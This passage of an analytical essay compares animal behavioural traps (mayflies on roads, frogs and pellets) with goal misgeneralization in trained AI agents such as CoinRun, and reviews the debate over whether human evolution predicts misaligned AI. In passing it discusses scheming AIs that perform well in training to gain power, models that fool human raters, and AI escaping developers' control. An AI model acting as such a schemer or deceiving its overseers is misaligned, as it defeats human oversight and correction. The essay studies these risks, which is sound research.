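The mayfly easily meets the test of plasticity and persistence, since the swarm followed the plastic when the researchers moved it, and mayflies released elsewhere flew back. It is also a better example of goal-directedness than the CoinRun agent by the standard of the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a goal-directed process has an endpoint and stops when it reaches it. A mayfly stops when it has laid its eggs, whereas the CoinRun agent went through the end wall and kept going. "Going right" therefore describes the agent's behaviour well but has no endpoint.

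The hatchling is borderline for a similar reason, since reaching a lamp does not complete its journey. "Use brightness to find the sea" describes its behaviour better than "reach the lamp", and under that description the hatchling has the right goal but follows an unreliable cue.

How the moth is classified depends on what counts as "non-trivial". A flying insect near a lamp keeps its back tilted towards the light quite accurately, and someone could call that its goal. Nagel might have agreed, since he counted the regulation of water in the blood as goal-directed. But the reflex normally helps the insect fly, and near a lamp it disrupts flight, so for the whole animal this is a capability failure, at least over the last metre or two. Moths that fly straight to a lamp from further away may belong elsewhere in the table.

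The gull chick may not have failed, because nobody has measured any harm from pecking a rod. "Reflex" is a rough label for a response that weakens with repetition. To show that a chick pursues the rod, someone would have to move the rod or block the chick's path and see whether the chick found another route.

Shah and colleagues' definition, strictly applied, fits few animals because it requires that a little tuning could produce the right behaviour, and a mayfly lives too briefly for much tuning. The northern quoll fits much better because it hunts toads skilfully and a single sickening meal can teach it to avoid them.

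Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a practical reason for separating the two kinds of failure. They consider an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring those results. Better predictions would help if the agent were incompetent, but if its scoring were wrong, they could make matters worse by helping it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Likewise, a better sense of gravity might free a moth from a lamp, but better flying would only help a mayfly reach the road.

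### The frog and the pellet

A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things. These are usually flies, but the frog will also swallow lead pellets if an experimenter sends them past at the right speed and distance. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the signal from the frog's eye to its brain represents. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the signal represents food, but if it represents something small, dark and moving, the frog was right about the pellet, which just happened not to be food.

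The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out the main answers. All of them are based on what the frog's signal is for, but their conclusions differ.

Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He saw a difficulty in bacteria that carry tiny magnets. The magnets guide them down to oxygen-free mud, but a bar magnet held above them leads them up to their deaths. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north, and selection favoured both because following magnetic north led to the mud. In 1986 Dretske proposed that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing can represent that thing with definite content. By that standard, an inborn signal like the frog's has no definite content. He later dropped this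 as a general requirement.

Ruth Millikan interprets the signal by looking at the system that uses it. Tongue-flicking helped the frog's ancestors survive only when the signal coincided with food, so she takes the signal to mean "frog food here" and to be mistaken when a pellet triggers it.

Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the signal. Selection favoured frogs' eyes that responded to small, dark, moving things because these were often food. It cannot have favoured them for detecting nutrition, which they cannot do. Neander therefore concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. Her theory still allows a frog to be wrong, for instance when brain damage makes it snap at an experimenter's hand.

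Choosing between "get the coin" and "go right" as the agent's goal raises the same problem. In training, the agent moved right, reached the end, touched the coin and earned the reward, and each of these steps helped to preserve the behaviour. On a view like Millikan's, the behaviour is for getting coins, because it succeeded only when a coin was there. On a view like Neander's, it is about whatever the network can respond to.

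Experiments can at least show what that is.

| Test | What it separates | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Move the coin | Getting the coin from reaching the end | The agent ran past the coin |
| Let the agent through the end wall | Reaching the wall from going right | It kept going right |
| Make the coin invisible | Noticing the coin from ignoring it | Its score hardly changed |

The last result comes from Shah and colleagues' own CoinRun agent, which apparently hit coins only by accident. When they trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, these agents learned to collect it wherever it was.

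Such tests can produce a ranking instead of a single goal. Brown and Young offered their agents pairs of objects that included a colour and two shapes no agent had seen in training, and an agent could also run out of time before reaching either object. The resulting ranking may describe an agent better than one named goal.

A test may be unnecessary if the policy is readable, though few large neural networks are as easy to read as a decision tree, which is a branching list of simple questions. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy was a decision tree. It had trained in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, but not to look for the goal. When trained in varied grids, the agent learned a policy that worked in those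 too.

Sometimes nobody can build a test that shows which goal an agent has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an agent that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. The agent may learn to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Only code that the engineer misjudges can distinguish the two, and the test works only if someone else knows that the engineer is wrong.

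Even a decisive experiment does not settle the philosophers' disagreement. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which enjoy seeing red and climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. Selection favours their liking for red only because the climb keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley. Pietroski suggested planting a red flag among the snorf. The kimu would rush towards it, which he took as evidence that they want to see red. Millikan accepts that red attracts them but still holds that their inner state means fewer snorf in that direction. The flag, like the moved coin, shows what controls the behaviour, but not whether to describe an inner state by its trigger or by the benefit that made it spread.

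Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, argues that nobody can choose between such descriptions without saying what they are for. Chickens give an alarm call when they see a hawk, but only if other chickens are there to benefit. Biologists translate the call as a warning of a predator overhead, and leave out the listeners, because that translation suits the behaviour they want to explain. The same approach works for CoinRun. "Go right" is the better description for predicting the agent's next move, but an explanation of why the behaviour exists, and of what has gone wrong when the agent passes a coin, also has to mention the coin.

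### Functions and intended goals

The CoinRun agent's developers wanted it to get the coin. Nobody wanted anything from the mayfly, so its failure needs some other standard.

Many philosophers of biology would judge a trait by its function. On the selected-effect account, a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of the trait did that caused selection to favour them. A heart's function is to pump blood, even if it is too damaged to do so. The function of a mayfly's attraction to polarized light is to find water, so when it leads the mayfly to a road instead, it fails by a standard that doesn't depend on a designer.

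A behaviour's function can differ from its goal even when nothing has gone wrong. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. Tests with artificial light could show that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought the movement's function was to keep their oxygen supply steady, while Okasha thinks it is more likely something like avoiding predators. In either case, the plankton pursue constant light because it usually brings another benefit, and an agent's behavioural objective relates to the reward that shaped it in the same way.

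Several philosophers argue that functions can come from learning as well as from selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that a pattern of weights gets its function from its role in reducing errors during training, much as a trait gets its function from its role in survival. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, for whom an outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) expresses less confidence that training a language model involves selection, but notes that learning is enough on Shea's account. Some such extension is necessary because a theory that relies only on evolutionary history struggles with language models, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out.

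With this extension, the moved coin and the asphalt road count as the same kind of failure. Going right persisted because it led to coins, and the attraction to polarized light persisted because it led to water. In the new settings, neither behaviour performs the function that explains why it persisted.

The account has no equivalent of a designer's wishes. Shah and colleagues distinguish what developers wish for, the score they actually use, and the goal that best describes the system's behaviour. A function corresponds to the score. If raters reward persuasive answers whether or not they are true, persuading raters becomes the function, and a model that fools them is performing it perfectly, even though its developers would be unhappy. Natural selection has no developers with wishes, so specification gaming, where the score differs from the wish, has no real counterpart there. Goal misgeneralization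 does have one, because it is a gap between the score and the goal that best describes the behaviour.

Functions are also less definite than written rewards. The mayfly's attraction led it to polarized light, then to water, then to surviving young, and selection favoured all three. If the attraction's function were only to reach polarized light, a mayfly that landed on the road would have succeeded. Most biologists would reject that description because it leaves out why the attraction was useful, but Dretske's example of the bacteria shows how hard it is to exclude by a general rule. CoinRun's reward doesn't have this ambiguity, because the developers' code rewards only the coin.

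Finally, something can have a function without having a goal, as the heart does. Butlin argues that a system has goals only if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to later. Systems trained by reinforcement learning meet this condition, even after training has stopped. A program that learns to label photographs does not, because its labels don't affect which photograph comes next. A mayfly's inherited attraction probably doesn't meet it either, though Butlin leaves the biological cases for later work.

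Awkwardly for his account, if the CoinRun agent's goal comes from the rewards that shaped it, that goal still seems to be the coin, and the agent fails at its own goal when it runs past the coin. Shah and colleagues would say that it is succeeding at a different goal. Both descriptions fit the same run, because the first takes the goal from the agent's history and the second takes it from the agent's present behaviour. AI researchers' concept of goal misgeneralization requires the second meaning of "goal" for what the agent pursues and something like the first for what it should have pursued.

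A preference can also remain after it has lost its function. An emu's wings no longer have the function of flight, because recent selection has not preserved them for flying. Brown and Young's agents kept some preference for features of their first goal after a second round of training that no longer rewarded those features. If functions depend on recent history, those preferences have lost their function as the emu's wings have, but unlike the wings, they still influence where the agent goes.

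## Does human evolution tell us anything about trained AI?

Humans are the animals that AI researchers cite most often when they compare evolution with training. Unlike mayflies, people built most of their new environment themselves, and some of them know what natural selection favours and still choose otherwise. The argument from human evolution usually goes like this:

1. Natural selection favoured humans whose genes spread.
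2. The resulting humans mostly want other things, such as sex, good food and status, which used to help their genes spread.
3. New technology, such as contraception, lets people have these things without that effect.
4. Training also favours whatever scores well, so a trained AI may want something that merely went with a high score in training, and new options may separate the two.

The "may" in the last step can mean that unintended goals are possible, that they are likely, or that human evolution shows what would cause them in an AI. One case is enough to prove that they are possible. Showing that they are likely requires many cases, or a good reason to think this one is typical. Showing what would cause them in an AI requires evidence that the same causes operate in both evolution and AI training.

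### From illustration to forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of the argument, asked in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, why natural selection had not given humans a concept of genetic fitness and strategies for increasing it. People with that concept and those strategies would stop eating fatty food once they learned that it no longer increased their fitness, and they would never have invented condoms. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives part of the answer. When our ancestors were about as clever as squirrels, they could not understand metabolism or chemistry, but a desire for tasty food worked without that understanding.

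Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the comparison more precise in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They examined training that produces a "mesa-optimizer", a learned program that itself searches for ways to reach some objective. Most organisms only follow inherited rules, but humans plan, and a human can plan not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest why a planner might end up with a proxy as its objective. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to work out how stubbing a toe affected its number of descendants before it knew that this was bad, whereas a child who feels pain and wants to avoid it knows at once. The simulated worm-eaters support this explanation, since they did best with a reward that was mostly for novelty.

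Langosco and colleagues used humans only to illustrate goal misgeneralization. Their evidence for it came from the agents they trained, so it does not depend on the comparison with evolution.

By 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares were using human evolution to support a forecast that an AI's abilities would generalize further than its good behaviour. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), a review of the debate that followed, quotes both at length. Yudkowsky's reason is that false beliefs get corrected when they lead to failed predictions, but nothing corrects a goal that matches the intended one in every training case and differs only elsewhere. Soares named the resulting event the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities leap forward and its good behaviour turns out to have been shallow. Humans reached the moon although selection never favoured skill at rocket engineering, and they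 used the same intelligence to invent condoms, which prevent the reproduction that selection did favour.

The 2025 book uses food to argue that developers can't predict what an AI will want, even if they know how they trained it. An alien who knew that our ancestors needed energy and salt might predict that people would love bear fat covered with honey and salt flakes. People buy ice cream instead, but the alien would not be far wrong, because ice cream is also sweet and fatty. The example suggests that someone who knows how a system was trained can predict roughly what kind of thing it will like, but not which particular thing. How much that matters depends on how much harm a slightly wrong prediction would do.

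Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, describes the rest of the book's argument in three steps: AI systems will end up with a tangle of strange drives, the world they would most like would be worthless to humans, and a superintelligent AI could bring that world about. Human evolution supports only the first step. Carlsmith accepts that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would be disastrous. But he thinks safety depends mainly on AI systems refusing chances to act against people. In his view, a system with quite alien motives might still refuse reliably, much as an image classifier can be reliable without seeing as people do.

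### Was fitness ever the target?

The argument's first premise is often shortened to "evolution optimized humans for fitness". Kaj Sotala, whose 2023 post Byrnes discusses, objected that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the thing selected for.

Suppose a breeder who prefers pale moths lets all of them breed, but only half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth leaves four offspring, the pale moths' average fitness is 4 and the dark moths' is 2. The breeder is selecting for paleness, and the fitness values only measure how strongly. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting. The direction of selection can also reverse, as it did for England's peppered moths, which became darker when soot blackened the cities and paler again when the air cleared. The Price equation fits this view because it describes the change in a trait and uses fitness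 only as a weight.

In Sotala's view, selection gave humans many separate desires, including desires to have children and to look after them, and most people still act on all of these. A desire for sex could not have been enough on its own, because a newborn needs years of care to survive. People have also long limited family size. Some foraging peoples, who had to carry small children over long distances, practised infanticide.

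One answer is that the favoured traits were not arbitrary. A breeder can pick any colour, but dark wings spread in sooty cities because dark moths survived to breed. The favoured colours all helped moths survive and reproduce. Training can work similarly when a program learns a game against improving opponents. A trick stops earning rewards once the opponents learn to counter it, even though the reward for winning has not changed.

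The argument also doesn't require evolution to have a single target. It requires only that the desire for sex spread partly because it led to children, and that with contraception it often no longer does. In those cases the trait fails to perform its function, regardless of what other traits do.

Sotala accepts that a goal formed in one setting can lead to very different results in another, and that nobody knows in advance how different. He rejects the stronger claim that human history shows AI systems will end up, by default, with goals their developers would not recognize. Humans neglect reproduction partly because selection also gave them other desires that compete with it. Developers who consistently reward one thing might get a system with fewer competing desires. This objection weakens the case that unintended goals are likely, but does not rule them out.

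### Ice cream as a training example

AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that comparing AI training with human evolution uses the wrong timescale. He compares training with what a person learns in one lifetime. A person eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and becomes more likely to eat it again. Anyone who knew the rewards would have predicted this, so in machine-learning terms nothing has misgeneralized.

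Pope also points out that no individual went through the shift from the old environment to the new one. Some people grew up hunting gazelles, and different people grew up with ice cream. But in goal misgeneralization, the same trained system encounters both environments. The table shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of timescale.

| Part of AI training | If natural selection is the training | If one lifetime is the training |
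|---|---|---|
| Reward | Having descendants | Innate rewards, such as a sweet taste |
| Training situations | Ancestral environments | Everything the person experiences |
| Trained system | A human with inherited desires | An adult with learned tastes |
| First taste of ice cream | A new situation after training | One more training example |

Pope is right about what happens within a lifetime, but his argument only moves the failure to the inherited reward. People inherit their pleasure in sweetness because selection favoured it where sugar was scarce. In the right-hand column, the person does exactly what the reward encourages, but the reward no longer serves its old function. An AI researcher would call that a badly specified reward, a mistake developers also make. The ice cream example is therefore still a warning about AI, though more about how rewards are chosen than how goals generalize.

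Pope argues more broadly that developers would repeat the human case only if they deliberately built a learner whose rewards left out what they cared about, let it learn vastly more than the outer process had, and left it unsupervised. Natural selection cannot adjust a child's rewards at the first taste of ice cream, but developers can change a reward as soon as they see what it encourages. However, some recent systems have something like a second level of learning. The language models that picked up risky habits from their own notes did so after training had ended.

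Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope's standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, because the mechanism always differs in some way. The answer to Mowshowitz is in Pope's example of an imaginary car maker, EVO-Inc, that uses landmines as hubcaps. What happens to its cars is no evidence about cars with ordinary hubcaps, however similar the companies look from outside.

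Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that unintended goals arise in 90% or in 30% of processes like evolution and AI training. If humans are a random example of these processes, their case raises the probability of the 90% hypothesis from 50% to 75%. If evolution and training work by unrelated causes, the probability stays at 50%. But humans are not a random example, because the people who chose them already knew the outcome. Human evolution is therefore at most modest evidence of how likely unintended goals are in trained AI.

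### Breeders and demigods

Some researchers who expect trouble from advanced AI also reject the usual analogy between human evolution and AI training. Byrnes compares the human genome to the code that developers write to train an agent, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. Evolution then corresponds, at most, to an outer search for a few good settings in that code. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* similarly argues that systems with many adjustable parameters learn differently from systems with few, so a large neural network is more like a learning brain than a genome.

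*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, proposes that training a model for a task is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection. The breeding analogy includes the developers' intentions, which have no counterpart in natural selection. Those intentions do not guarantee success, because breeders can select only for traits they can observe in the conditions where they keep the animals.

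Byrnes offers another replacement, a story about a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago to leave many descendants. Ev gave them brains that learn, along with innate rewards and penalties. She made them feel pain so they would avoid injury, enjoy sweetness so they would eat energy-rich food, and enjoy novelty so they would explore. She tested the design in Africa, adjusted it, and left.

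Ev returns in 2025 to find that people still avoid injury and enjoy sweet food. But they also take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and they satisfy their taste for exploration with video games. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Byrnes concludes that programmers who carefully choose an AI's innate rewards should expect similar surprises. The story avoids Pope's objection because it compares training to learning within a lifetime. Ev also has intentions, so it makes sense to say that the results departed from them. However, Ev is fictional, so the story can make a mechanism plausible but adds no new evidence that it operates in AI.

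People surprised Ev so much because they keep changing their own circumstances by producing new ideas, keeping the ones that seem right and building on them. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast is about AI systems that can do the same. In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available systems could not yet do this to any significant degree, and noted that AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture by itself. It has since done so, but in mathematics, software can check every step. Byrnes is more concerned with fields such as philosophy and business, where a system would have to rely on its own sense of what is plausible.

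*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects more bluntly that such a broad analogy might have been reasonable in 2005, when there was little else to go on, but that direct evidence of how AI systems generalize has replaced it. This seems right for systems like those already tested. The coin and maze experiments showed how many unusual training levels were enough to prevent a failure, which no study of human history could show. Byrnes would reply that good behaviour in today's systems is weak evidence about systems that keep transforming their own options. If so, the evolution argument matters most where there is no direct evidence to check it against.

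Developers also have advantages that Ev lacked. She was away for 100,000 years, whereas they can examine a system's internal activity, test it before release, monitor it in use and retrain it. Byrnes calls this an important point, but he doubts that tests before release can give much confidence, because nobody can test a system on ideas it has not yet had. He also expects that people will eventually let AI systems work without following every step. Evolution is not evidence for or against that expectation, which is about how people will behave.

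Carlsmith adds that selection could not make people care about genetic fitness as such, because nobody had the concept until recently. Language models, however, learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness from human writing, before developers train them to behave well. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand honesty without being motivated by it. Still, one of the main reasons humans ended up with proxies for fitness does not apply to these models in the same form, which makes a similar outcome less likely but not impossible.

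### Eight billion people

There are now more than eight billion humans, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that our species has abandoned reproduction. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, takes human history as evidence that evolution succeeded. Cannell notes that devices resembling condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives. If people could always limit births to some extent, modern contraception did not suddenly break a previously intact link between sex and reproduction. Katja Grace, another researcher who writes about AI risk, has also questioned whether humans have really abandoned natural selection.

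In Byrnes's generous summary of their case, most people have far fewer children than they could, but humanity has not died out, many people still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. If developers are in Ev's position, this is good news for them.

However, population size is a poor measure of what selection favours, because a person's share of the next generation's genes can fall while the population grows. The growth to eight billion people is evidence that farming and medicine kept more children alive, not that people want to spread their genes. Byrnes remarks that people who wanted that would offer their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

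Whether evolution "succeeded" also depends on what counts as success. Byrnes imagines that future humans replace their DNA with a sturdier molecule. Ev, his personification of evolution, could be delighted or horrified, because either reaction is consistent with everything she did 100,000 years ago. Actual natural selection has no attitudes, so the answer is even less definite. AI developers can at least say which outcomes they would welcome, though they may not have considered every outcome in advance.

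Cannell's reading still counts against any claim that unintended goals must soon ruin the intended result. Rough desires that suited small bands of foragers also worked, without redesign, in farming villages and industrial cities, and the population grew enormously. But this too is a single case, so it shows that imperfect proxies can keep producing roughly the intended result through great changes, not that they usually do. Falling birth rates also leave the final outcome uncertain.

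### If selection went on for much longer

Selection on humans has not stopped, though people in this debate treat present-day humans as its finished product. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks which people would come to dominate if technology stayed at its present level and selection continued for a vastly longer time.

They might value the spread of their genes for its own sake. They might instead value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible, and never think about genes. Or they might care about a distant goal, such as the triumph of an ideology, and have many children to give their side more power later.

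The last group corresponds to what Carlsmith calls a schemer, an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power for its own purposes. All three groups would have large families, so no one could tell them apart from a census. If large families stopped being advantageous, the second group would go on having children, while the third would stop once doing so no longer served the ideology. The CoinRun agent posed a simpler version of the same problem, since its behavior in training did not show whether it was pursuing the coin.

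Carlsmith has no firm view about which group would win. People already value things close to genetic fitness, such as children and a flourishing family, so a small change might lead them to the first or second outcome. But a great many long-term goals would also give people a reason to have large families, so one of those might be just as close to what people value now. He finds it plausible that groups with long-term ideologies would dominate, since some of the groups with the most children today seem to have such ideologies.

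The thought experiment corrects the usual argument's narrow focus on the period just after the environment changed. With enough further selection, humans might come to match the new environment very closely, but their behaviour could still arise from motives that would not survive the next change. Carlsmith cautions that selection acts on genomes that build brains, that culture also evolves, and that humans have no clear counterpart to an AI's chance of escaping its developers' control. In a better comparison, selection would act directly on whole brains that already contained the concept of genetic fitness. He offers the example to prompt intuition, so it supports a possibility but doesn't show how likely each outcome would be in an AI.

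### A mayfly does not learn to like roads

Most of these objections depend on something specific to humans, such as a long childhood or a population of billions. A mayfly inherits its attraction to polarized light and has little time to learn anything else. Pope asks for a case where a rule formed in one environment is applied in another with no new training in between. A mayfly that mistakes a road for water therefore comes much closer to this than a person who likes ice cream.

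Sotala's objection has little force here either, because the attraction had one identifiable use, finding water, so the argument doesn't depend on claiming that selection aimed at fitness in general. The result is also a failure, since the eggs laid on asphalt die. The gap between genome and policy remains, but it is narrower in an animal that learns so little. The mayfly case also rests on experiments, whereas we can't run an experiment to see how human history would have gone without contraception.

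This case is therefore better evidence about mechanism than the human case. As with the CoinRun agent, a rule that produced skilled behavior persisted after the correlation that had made it spread no longer held.

Using mayflies instead of people as the example removes most of what made the original argument alarming. A mayfly is not the kind of planner Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. It did not build the road and gained no new abilities from it, so it doesn't support the forecast that abilities will improve faster than good behaviour. Byrnes makes a similar distinction when he imagines Ev designing wasps and trees as well as people. Wasps and trees usually fail because of outside changes, such as a colder climate or a new species, and only humans have transformed their own surroundings so fast and so completely. The objection that developers can inspect and retrain a system applies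 equally to the mayfly comparison.

Other animals could in principle help estimate how likely goal misgeneralization is, because there are so many species. The traps documented so far can't provide that estimate, since biologists mostly looked for traps where they already suspected them. Estimating how often inherited preferences fail would require a random sample of species and of environmental changes. Someone would then still have to show that the rate for animals applies to AI.
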